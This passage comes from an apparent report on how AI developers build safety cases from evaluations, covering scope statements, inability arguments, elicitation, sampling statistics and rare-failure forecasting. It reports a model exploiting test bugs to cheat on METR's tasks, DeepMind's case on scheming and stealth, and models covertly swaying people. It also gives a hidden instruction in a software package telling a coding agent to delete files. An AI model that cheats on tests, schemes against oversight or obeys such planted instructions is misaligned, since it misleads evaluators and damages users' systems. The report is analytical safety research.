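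The margin has to be based on the threshold in the safety case. Two percentage points may be a sensible margin for a bias benchmark, but it would be far too wide for the coding agent. An increase of that size would mean 2,000 more destructive sessions in every 100,000, and the company claims there will be at most one. The company could test only whether the deployed agent is worse than the tested one, since the claim still holds if it is safer. It would still need a margin well below 1 in 100,000 and a very large number of sessions to show that any increase is within that margin.

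### Saying which configuration the evidence covers

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that developers state the scope of their evidence along with the result. They argue that behaviour depends on the model, the scaffold and the context of use, so testing the model alone cannot show how two products built on the same weights differ. For example, one medical assistant might answer a question about drug interactions immediately, while another first asks what else the patient is taking.

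They tested the idea with three models and four system prompts. One prompt left the model as a plain chatbot. The others told it to ask for missing information, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to state its assumptions and explain how the user could check the answer. Two trained coders, who did not know which prompt had been used, scored each of the 180 conversations from 0 to 2 on how much it helped the user verify the answer.

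On questions that left out important details, the verification prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o scored 0.33 with every prompt. Llama 4 Scout scored 1.25 as a plain chatbot and 0.50 with the verification prompt. So the same instruction can greatly improve one model's score and do little for another's, which agrees with Gringras's results on sycophancy.

The study has only 12 such conversations for each model and prompt, but the result for Claude is large enough to be convincing. The result for GPT-4o is harder to interpret, because a flat average over so few conversations does not establish equivalence. Vishwarupe and colleagues call GPT-4o "saturated", but 0.33 is near the bottom of the scale, and a stronger prompt might still have had an effect.

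Their proposed statement replaces "model M is aligned" with "model M under scaffold S in deployment context C scores X on dimensions D". Developers can write "not measured" wherever they have no evidence. For the coding company, an honest version would be:

> The 16-bit checkpoint ran in the company's own scaffold, with a command line and a file editor but no monitor. It produced no flagged sessions in 30,000 runs of 300 written tasks in sealed projects.

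That sentence is much less impressive than "the agent is safe", but a reader can see immediately what is missing. The format still needs the threshold, period and confidence level that a safety claim requires.

One of their rules seems wrong. They say evidence about a model's responses gives an upper bound on what developers can claim about a deployed system. If this means deployment can only make a score worse, their own experiment contradicts it, since Claude did far better with the verification prompt than as a plain chatbot. A test in one configuration doesn't bound the others in either direction without a further argument.

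The scope statement should also include conversation length, because a model may refuse a request at first and give in after several follow-up questions. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic published a paper on 13 November 2026 criticising single-prompt tests. In Anthropic's example, a user planning a romance scam presents it step by step as help for a widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Anthropic recommends having another model play the user, so that the conversation can develop, and failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

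Testing whole conversations with a simulated user changes what is measured as well as the test conditions. As with repeated tries at xAI's restricted questions, the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of turns. A model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, independently at each turn, has about an 18% chance of failing at least once in 20 turns, so a developer cannot use the 1% figure to support a claim about whole conversations. The simulated user is still a proxy for real users, who may be more persistent or inventive.

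### When there are too many configurations to test

The obvious objection is that nobody can test every configuration. Suppose the coding company supports two levels of precision, five scaffolds, ten sets of tools and 200 customers' system prompts. Repeating the original 30,000 sessions for each of the 20,000 possible configurations would take 600 million sessions, as many as customers would run in fifty years at the current rate. Vishwarupe and colleagues also consider the related objection that testing whole products makes it hard to compare models. They suggest that laboratories agree on a few standard scaffolds. This would make comparison easier, but a standard scaffold is still a proxy for the one a customer uses.

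The objection is right about exhaustive testing, but a developer can restrict the claim, test the worst case or bound the differences.

The simplest option is for the company to limit its safety case to its own scaffold, one level of precision and an approved list of tools. It would then have to block other configurations or admit that it has no evidence about them. If half of its customers use another firm's scaffold, the safety case leaves the risk from their use unexamined, however strong it is for the other customers.

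Testing the worst case works best for capabilities, where the developer can remove the safeguards and supply the best tools and scaffold available. For other behaviour there may be no single worst case. Map-reduce was the worst of the four configurations for Opus on sycophancy and the best for Llama 4. It also lowered the average score on TruthfulQA by 19.3 points and raised the average score on XSTest and OR-Bench by 8.4. A developer can run a short test on many configurations and then examine the worst few closely, but must repeat this for each model and each kind of harm. A short test will also miss rare failures.

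To bound the differences between the tested and deployed configurations, the developer changes one component at a time and shows that each change has only a small effect. But the effect of several changes together may not equal the sum of their separate effects. Two changes that each lower the score by one point could lower it by ten together if one removes information that the other relies on. So the developer also has to test some combinations, starting with those where it can see how one component might interfere with another.

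The coding company would probably need all three. It should first rerun its test on the final 8-bit weights with the monitor on, which takes no more work than the original test and removes the need to argue about either difference. It could limit its claim to its own scaffold for now, and check a random selection of customers' system prompts for any that make the agent behave much worse. It should test the agent separately on copies of live databases and cloud accounts that are realistic enough to show what it would destroy, because tests with a file editor don't show how much damage it could do there.

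## From test tasks to the capability the threshold names

A developer can test exactly the system it plans to release and still not test the capability named in its threshold. If the threshold concerns attacks on a power grid, the developer can't have the model attack a real one. It has to give the model smaller tasks in a safe environment, then argue that a model that fails them could not carry out the attack.

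In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, several of whom worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, wrote out this inability argument in full for cyberattacks. At the time, developers mostly relied on inability arguments, often without spelling them out.

### The cyber template

The template goes from the harm to the test in five steps:

1. A risk model names an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a person without technical expertise uses the AI system to find and exploit security flaws in critical national infrastructure.
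2. The developer chooses test tasks that stand in for this work. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the system has to find a piece of text hidden in a practice target.
3. The developer sets a limit on the score. The limit marks the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next kind of attacker up, and the best way to find it is to have real novices and apprentices try the tasks with only a search engine.
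4. The system attempts the tasks with strong elicitation and stays below the limit.
5. The developer concludes that the system cannot raise a novice to the level of an apprentice.

Developers should test whether a system can help with at least the easiest attacks that could cause unacceptable harm, because a system that cannot is unlikely to help with harder ones. This inference is usually reasonable, although a model can be good at a hard task and poor at an easier one.

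The template covers only known kinds of attack in this way. For new kinds, it relies on the developer's promises to monitor use after release, revise the safety case and take the system offline in an emergency. No argument connects these promises to the claim about new attacks, a pattern that Feakins and colleagues at York criticised. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could arrive faster than anyone can respond, and that a developer has strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

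The sketch by Buhl and colleagues has a numerical risk limit, but the template does not. Goemans and colleagues, including Buhl, left it out because they thought nobody could yet reliably connect test scores to such a limit.

### When failing the test means failing the real task

Without the diagrams, the argument is short:

> If the system could do the real task, it would succeed at the test task.
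> It fails the test task.
> Therefore it cannot do the real task.

The logic is valid, so the conclusion is as good as the two premises, and the first premise is the more demanding. It requires that failing the tests implies that the risk model is of no concern, a condition that Goemans and colleagues state. Elsewhere they describe test tasks only as ones on which performance correlates with the real capability. That is too weak, because even if models with better test scores tend to be better attackers, a particular model could do badly on the tests and still be good at the attack.

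The premise also depends on how testers compare with attackers. An attacker may spend months learning how to get the most out of a model, while a tester has a week. The full premise is that if any attacker covered by the claim could get the system to do the real task, the testers could get it to do the test task. This is an upper-bound warrant applied to tasks and effort as well as to configurations.

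Suppose the real task is to find an unknown flaw in the 2,000 files of a power plant's control software. In the test, the developer gives the system one file, tells it that the file contains a flaw of the same kind, and asks it to point to the faulty lines. A system that could do the real task could also do the test task, because finding the flaw among 2,000 files includes recognising it in the right one. If the system fails on a wide range of such files, with as much time and as many tools as an attacker would have, the developer has a good argument that it cannot do the real task.

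Now suppose a test requires the system to find and exploit a flaw in a small practice program, by itself, in an hour and without the internet. Although the program is much simpler than the plant's software, the test could still underestimate the risk, because the attacker in the risk model is a person who can take weeks, look things up and correct the system's mistakes. The system could fail every run and still give that person the help they needed. To measure that help, the developer could run a human uplift study, which compares novices who use the system with novices who only have a search engine. The developer would also want automated tests, because an attacker with some skill could build an agent that does better than a person chatting with the model.

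The easier a test is, the more strongly failing it suggests that a system lacks the dangerous capability, but models also pass easier tests sooner. A system that finds the flaw in a single file may still be unable to find it among 2,000, so a pass doesn't show that the system is dangerous, only that the developer can't use this argument for its safety. A developer who wants to release a product therefore has a reason to choose tasks that the system happens to be bad at, and Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders check the choice.

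### Google DeepMind's case on scheming

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an argument that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue goals its developer did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined the argument using Assurance 2.0 in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six of them spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

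The top-level claim is that a model in a given deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if it had the wrong goals. DeepMind argued that to cause such harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about itself and its deployment and being able to use them. DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on five stealth tasks and eleven situational-awareness tasks, and concluded from its poor results that it was not capable enough to cause such harm.

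The reviewers found problems at every level of the argument. The claim leaves "severe harm" undefined, and "model" may or may not include a scaffold, tools or memory. "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The claim covers any harm from a misaligned model, but the argument addresses only scheming. DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months, but did not specify a measurable sign that it had expired.

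The reviewers also dispute that severe harm takes exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. Ordinary oversight didn't prevent either failure. These were accidents, so they are weaker evidence about how much stealth a deliberate saboteur would need. But they contradict one of DeepMind's supporting premises, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

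The test tasks were less varied than their number suggests. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tasks check whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish its work, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests among the eleven. They thought only two of the five stealth tasks meaningfully supported the claim. In another stealth task, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time. That result does not support a claim of inability, although the reviewers regard the task as a test of persuasion more than of stealth.

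DeepMind acknowledged that its tests might be too hard or too specific. A test that is too hard would undermine the inability argument, because a model could fail it and still manage the real task. The tests also ran mostly on the model alone and within single sessions. A deployed agent can keep a memory between sessions, and its prompts and tools may supply information that the tested model had to find on its own.

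Barrett and colleagues concluded that the results give "moderate" support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on these tasks, and "weak" support to the claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in deployment. The second rating is lower because that claim also requires an inference from the test tasks to the deployed system. They left out numerical estimates because they found the necessary probabilities too subjective. They judged the case by the standard for a release decision, though they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it for one. The case deserves more credit as research, and the reviewers praise how openly it sets out its argument and some of its weaknesses.

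### Weak elicitation

A model may fail a task because the tester did not try hard enough. Goemans and colleagues call this prosaic under-elicitation, to distinguish it from deliberate underperformance by the model. They think the effort should depend on the attacker. A few sensible prompts may be enough if the risk model concerns novices. For a skilled attacker, testers need the best methods available, including tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. Testers should keep improving the set-up until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further work improves results little.

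This stopping rule is sensible, but it can mislead. Suppose the limit on a set of cyber tasks is 50%. The model scores 20% with a plain prompt, 38% with tools and 44% after fine-tuning, and another week of work adds nothing. The testers stop and report that the model is below the limit. An attacker then trains it on a private collection of software flaws and reaches 55%. The testers did their job properly, but their conclusion was false because they had run out of their own ideas while someone else had a better one.

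Goemans and colleagues recognise that a state might have such data and recommend a cautious limit. With a limit of 35%, the developer in this example would have stopped relying on inability as soon as it added the tools. Nobody knows in general how wide this margin should be. It should probably be wider for a model whose weights are public, because outsiders can keep improving it and the developer cannot withdraw it.

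UK AISI, the institute behind much of this work, describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says its methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. It has begun to standardise its own experiments. NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, treats elicitation experiments as part of test design in its guide to automated testing (2026). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that only seven of the twelve published company policies covered elicitation; the exceptions were those of Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA.

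### What the EU Code requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific. Developers can choose to use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 4.1, a developer that signs the Code must define measurable risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. To show that the model is still below that tier, the developer will usually need an inability argument.

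The rules on elicitation are in Appendix 3.2. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must test models with elicitation methods that

- are at least state of the art;
- minimise under-elicitation, and deception by the model during the test;
- match the capabilities of potential misuse actors;
- match the model's expected context of use.

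Suitable measures include changing the model's inference compute, adjusting rate limits, adding scaffolds and tools, fine-tuning, and improving prompts.

The last two requirements are separate. If the attacker in the risk model is a well-funded group that could fine-tune the model, a developer who only tries different prompts has not matched that attacker. If customers will connect the model to a browser and a database, the developer has to test it with both, even if the attacker would have neither. The company with the coding agent would not meet this requirement, because it tested without its customers' live databases.

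Matching an attacker leaves no room for error if the developer has underestimated the attacker, so the limit needs a margin. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes the Code's risk tiers as having built-in safety margins. A test result also becomes outdated as elicitation improves. The recitals in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) call for developers to keep assessing risks over a model's whole life, including after release.

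### When the measurement gives no upper limit

An inability argument needs tasks that the model fails, and capable models fail few. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. It exploited bugs in the test or used methods that the task did not allow. The model's time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

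| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

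If METR counts cheating as failure, it may understate the model's ability, because a model that found a shortcut might have solved the task without one. If it counts cheating as success, it credits the model with work it did not do. If it excludes the cheating attempts, it loses all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. A developer who wants an upper bound would have to use the highest figure, but that figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, so the test does not give an upper bound.

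METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, and that it was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR may well be right, but this is a forecast from earlier models, and it would fail if the new model were a break from the trend. Outsiders also cannot check the scores that OpenAI shared privately. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

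Cheating made an existing problem worse. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) explains that the results become more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models complete more of the tasks. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and changed those for older models less. METR can add longer tasks, but writing them and timing people on them takes time, and a newer model may be out by then.

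### A laboratory trial with novices

Even a precise score on the test tasks can be a poor guide to what people achieve with a model. AI models outperform experts on several biology benchmarks, and developers worry that the models could help a novice make a biological weapon. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much models help novices in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models. Participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

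The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the trial found no sign that AI helped people complete the tasks, but the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling.

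The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A developer who cited the trial as proof that AI gives novices no help would be mistaking "no significant difference" for equivalence.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

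Compared with a quiz, the trial comes much closer to measuring what the thresholds describe. OpenAI's "High" level for biology, for instance, concerns "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. An internet without AI is a reasonable stand-in for those tools, but OpenAI does not put a number on "meaningful". If it meant a tenfold increase, the trial would be good evidence that these models were below the threshold for participants like these, but if it meant a 40% increase, the pooled estimate would be right at the limit.

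For an inability argument, a benchmark that exaggerates how much a model helps novices errs in the safer direction, because it makes the developer more cautious. But the exaggeration may not last, because novices who learn to use AI better could get more from the same model without any change in its benchmark score. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. An expert, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, might already get more from the model.

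The trial also used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 becoming available near the end. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so blocked requests do not explain the result. But nobody fine-tuned the models or built special tools for the participants, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate. A safety case for a newer model would need a new trial, or a reason to think it helps novices no more than these models did.

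### When the model passes the tests

Once a model passes the test tasks, the developer can try harder ones that are closer to the real tasks. This can restore the argument for a while, as long as the new tasks are no harder than the real ones. Eventually the model will pass every test the developer can safely run, or fail only tests that a real attacker would not have to pass.

The developer then needs a different claim, and Goemans and colleagues describe two. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards prevent the system from causing the harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the system could cause the harm but will reliably behave well. Better elicitation cannot establish either claim, because it shows how much a model can do. A control argument needs evidence that the safeguards withstand attempts to get round them, and a trustworthiness argument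 needs evidence of what the model does when nothing stops it.

A safety case can easily shift from one kind of argument to another. DeepMind presented its scheming case as an inability argument, but the reviewers noticed that it depends on human oversight. If the model needs great stealth only because people are watching it, the case also needs evidence that they watch it well enough, and DeepMind gave none from operation. METR considers limited capability the more important protection against catastrophic loss of control for now, but expects alignment to matter more as models improve.

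The company with the coding agent could not have used an inability argument. Its agent runs commands on customers' systems, so it can delete a database. The company has to show how rarely the agent deletes one without being asked.

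## From a finite test to a failure rate in use

The company needs a sampling warrant to show how rarely its agent destroys something, because the warrant lets it turn the number of failures in a test into a limit on the failure rate in use. Its test produced no flags in 30,000 sessions, but that isn't enough to support a limit of 1 in 100,000. Even if the test sessions were exactly like customers' sessions, the result would only support a limit of 1 in 10,000.

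### What a clean test can show

Suppose the agent fails in each session with probability p, and one session has no effect on another. The chance that all n sessions are clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the failure rate at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance:

> (1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. So n × p ≈ 3, or

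> p ≈ 3/n.

With 30,000 clean sessions, the limit is 1 in 10,000. An agent with five times the permitted failure rate would still have had a 22% chance of a clean test. To support a limit of 1 in 100,000, the company needs about 300,000 clean sessions. If one session fails, it needs about 474,000 in total, and if two fail, about 630,000. (A forensic laboratory that reports no errors in 300 trials faces the same arithmetic, and can claim an error rate of at most 1%.)

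The 95% means that if the failure rate were above the limit, a test this long would show no failures at most 5% of the time (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It is not the chance that the agent meets the limit. The company must also choose the length of the test in advance. If it plans 300,000 sessions but extends the test to 474,000 after one failure, an agent right at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

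A good agent can fail the test by bad luck. If its true failure rate is 1 in a million, a tenth of the rate the company claims, the agent has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300,000 sessions. A planned test of 474,000 sessions that allows one failure cuts the chance of rejecting this agent to 8%.

Even 300,000 clean sessions are probably too few, because an agent that misses the threshold could still pass by luck up to 5% of the time, and 5% is the company's whole allowance for error. To reserve one percentage point of that allowance for each of its four substitution steps, the company needs 99% confidence from the test, which takes about 460,000 clean sessions. The second model may also miss some failures. If it catches only 80% of destructive actions, the company needs 375,000 clean sessions instead of 300,000 for 95% confidence. To measure that percentage, the company has to run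 the second model on sessions in which the agent is already known to have done damage.

### When sessions are related

The calculation so far treats the 30,000 sessions as independent, but the company ran the same 300 tasks 100 times each. If the agent handles a task safely the first time, it will probably do so the next 99 times, and those runs add little information. Survey statisticians use a formula for this:

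> effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of runs per task and r is the correlation between two runs of the same task. The formula is only a rough guide for rare failures, but it shows how much this correlation can matter.

| Correlation r | Effective number of sessions | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,750 | 1 in 920 |
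| 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

In the last row, the agent either always fails on a task or never does, so the company learns nothing from repeating any of the 300 tasks. A test with no failures can't show which row is right, because estimating r requires failures. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, handle this by letting the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous run failed. The assessor states in advance how confident they are that failures tend to follow one another. The simpler remedy is to run many more tasks, each only once or a few times.

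### Weighting the test by real use

Engineers call the frequencies of different inputs and situations in real use the operational profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a reliability claim has to state whose profile it covers, because two groups of customers can run the same system and meet its faults at very different rates. The failure rate in use is a weighted sum:

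> rate in use = sum over input types of (share in use × failure rate for that type)

Suppose the coding agent fails in 1 of every million ordinary sessions and 500 of every million risky ones, such as those with access to a live database. The company's limit is 10 failures per million sessions.

| | Risky share | Calculation | Failures per million | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 50% | 0.50 × 1 + 0.50 × 500 | 250 | No |
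| Use by careful customers | 1% | 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 500 | 6 | Yes |
| Use by bolder customers | 3% | 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 500 | 16 | No |

The agent is the same in every row. For careful customers, the raw failure rate from the test is about 40 times too high, and relying on it would wrongly fail the agent. With bolder customers, the agent's failure rate exceeds the limit even though 97% of their sessions are ordinary.

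The company can stay within the limit only if risky sessions make up less than about 1.8% of use, so it has to know their share quite precisely. If 10 of 1,000 sessions in an early trial are risky, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, and at 1.8% the company would be right at the limit.

Test sets are often full of risky cases because testers are looking for faults to fix. Zhao distinguishes this from testing to estimate reliability, and illustrates the difference with a study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults in them each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. The number of ways testers found to break an agent is therefore a poor guide to how often it will break in use.

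Reweighting corrects the mix of sessions, but it doesn't make up for testing too few of them. The worked example assumes that the company knows both failure rates. If it instead had to estimate them from 10,000 sessions of each type, it would expect about five failures in the risky sessions and none in the ordinary ones. The upper bound on the failure rate for ordinary sessions would then be 300 per million, which alone is 30 times the company's limit. The company would still need to test hundreds of thousands of ordinary sessions, even though most of the danger is in the risky ones.

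Researchers can reduce this burden with importance sampling, which applies the same weighting to individual cases. They test failure-prone cases more often than these occur in use, then give each failure less weight. If risky sessions make up 50% of the test and 1% of use, each failure in a risky session counts as a fiftieth of a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) samples answers from a deliberately unsafe model and reweights them to estimate how often the real model would give a harmful answer to the same query. This method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answer.

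An estimate that needs fewer evaluations still applies only to the inputs it assumes. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, one answer in ten might exceed a certain length, and one in ten of those might exceed a greater length. Four such steps reach a rate of 1 in 10,000. Their method needs as few as 200 evaluations, but it generates prompts from random points in another model's vocabulary. They warn against reading the results as failure rates in deployment.

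### New uses and hostile users

The weighted sum is valid only if the failure rate within each type is the same in the test and in use. The rates can differ even when customers mean no harm. Sclar and colleagues, whose study Zhao cites, found that the accuracy of one Llama 2 model varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. So the company has to sample how customers phrase and lay out their requests, as well as the kinds of job they bring.

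A new use is worse because the table has no row for it. Suppose customers start using the agent to manage hospital servers, a use the company never tested, and it fails in 1% of these sessions. If these make up 1 in 1,000 of all sessions, they add 10 failures per million sessions and use up the whole limit.

Attackers look for inputs that cause failures and then repeat them, so the past frequency of such inputs doesn't predict their future frequency. For example, someone might hide an instruction to delete files in a public software package. If the agent opens that package in 1 in 10,000 sessions and obeys half the time, the failure rate rises by 50 per million sessions. For this kind of risk, the company needs evidence of how well the agent resists determined attacks, because the average failure rate over ordinary customers doesn't measure that.

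### How low a rate testing can reach

Two papers from 1993 explain why engineers can't establish extremely low failure rates by testing alone. Civil aircraft systems had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that engineers testing one copy would wait, on average, about 1.1 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

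Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the problem. Butler and Finelli used data on six programs and assumed that each repair would keep reducing the failure rate as earlier repairs had. To bring one of the programs to the required failure rate, engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last would take 340,000 years. By then, most of the remaining faults cause failures so rarely that testers hardly ever see one.

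Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, treat the same problem with Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief and update it with evidence. If an observer knows nothing beforehand and a system then runs for time T without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

> T / (T + t).

When t equals T, the chance is one half. After 30,000 clean sessions, the coding company should therefore expect an even chance of a failure in the next 30,000, which is about one day of customers' use. Littlewood and Strigini admit that total ignorance is unrealistic, but a modest amount of prior knowledge changes the result only slightly.

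AI developers have one advantage over aircraft engineers: they can easily run many copies of a model at once. If each session takes an hour, 10,000 copies of the coding agent can finish 300,000 sessions in 30 hours. The company can therefore test against a limit of 1 in 100,000, though finding enough realistic jobs is harder than running them. Copies don't help with the limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which is one in ten million per year for the whole deployment. To support that limit by observation alone, the developer would need about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe.

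### What prior evidence adds

A developer usually knows something about a system before testing it. For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference, a cautious way to use such knowledge. Most Bayesian methods need a complete prior distribution, which specifies how likely each possible failure rate is. Few assessors can justify one, so Zhao and colleagues ask only for a partial belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the rate is below 1 in a million". They then use the least favourable prior distribution that fits that belief.

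For a clean test, the least favourable case is easy to picture. If the agent is as good as the developer believes, it is only just that good, and if it is bad, it is only just bad enough to break the limit. Let q be the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most e, and let p be the limit. After n clean sessions, confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

> q(1 − e)^n / [q(1 − e)^n + (1 − q)(1 − p)^n].

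With e at 1 in a million and p at 1 in 100,000, the coding company would need the following tests to reach 95% confidence:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in a million | Clean sessions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 571,000 |
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 173,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |

So strong prior evidence can cut the test by more than two-thirds. (The first two rows exceed 300,000 because a Bayesian's 95% is a degree of belief that the agent meets the limit, which the earlier 95% was not.) But when prior confidence is high, most of the final confidence comes from the prior. A company that starts 90% confident and runs only its original 30,000 sessions ends 92% confident. In a more extreme example from Littlewood and Strigini, an engineer wants to be 50% confident that a system will run for a million hours but can test it for only a thousand. With one of the priors they try, the engineer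 has to be 46% confident before the test, and a test without failures raises that to 50%.

A good track record is rarely enough to justify such confidence. Under Littlewood and Strigini's assumptions, a company whose last five agents all met the limit could be only 6/7, or about 86%, confident that the next one will meet it too. The company would also have to know that all five did meet the limit and that the new agent resembles them, which is doubtful for a more capable model.

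A simple safeguard may justify a stronger claim. The company's claim covers only damage that the customer can't easily undo, so the company could back up the data before each risky command. Suppose the agent attempts a destructive action in 1 in 1,000 sessions, and the backup fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, unrecoverable damage occurs in 1 in 100,000 sessions, and the company can check each part with a much shorter test than it would need to check the combined rate directly. But Littlewood and Strigini warn against assuming independence, because a case that defeats one protection is often hard for another. For example, an agent with permission to delete a database may also have permission to delete the backup, so the company should store the backup where the agent can't reach it.

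### Forecasting failures too rare for the test

A developer can also address the limits of testing by extrapolating from test results. A model's answers to the same query vary, so a query that usually produces a refusal may produce dangerous instructions once in a million tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, call the chance that a query produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. Because this probability varies continuously, a developer can learn from queries that have not yet caused a failure.

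Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums and minimums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

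Here is an invented example in which the score rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 9 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 55 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 7 | Forecast |

A developer who saw only the test would probably consider the model safe. To find the chance of at least one bad answer in deployment, the developer combines the probabilities for all n queries:

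> 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

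The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of those errors probably concerned tiny probabilities, since the average difference between the forecast and true probabilities was below 0.02. But a safety case with a very low threshold depends on forecasting tiny probabilities accurately.

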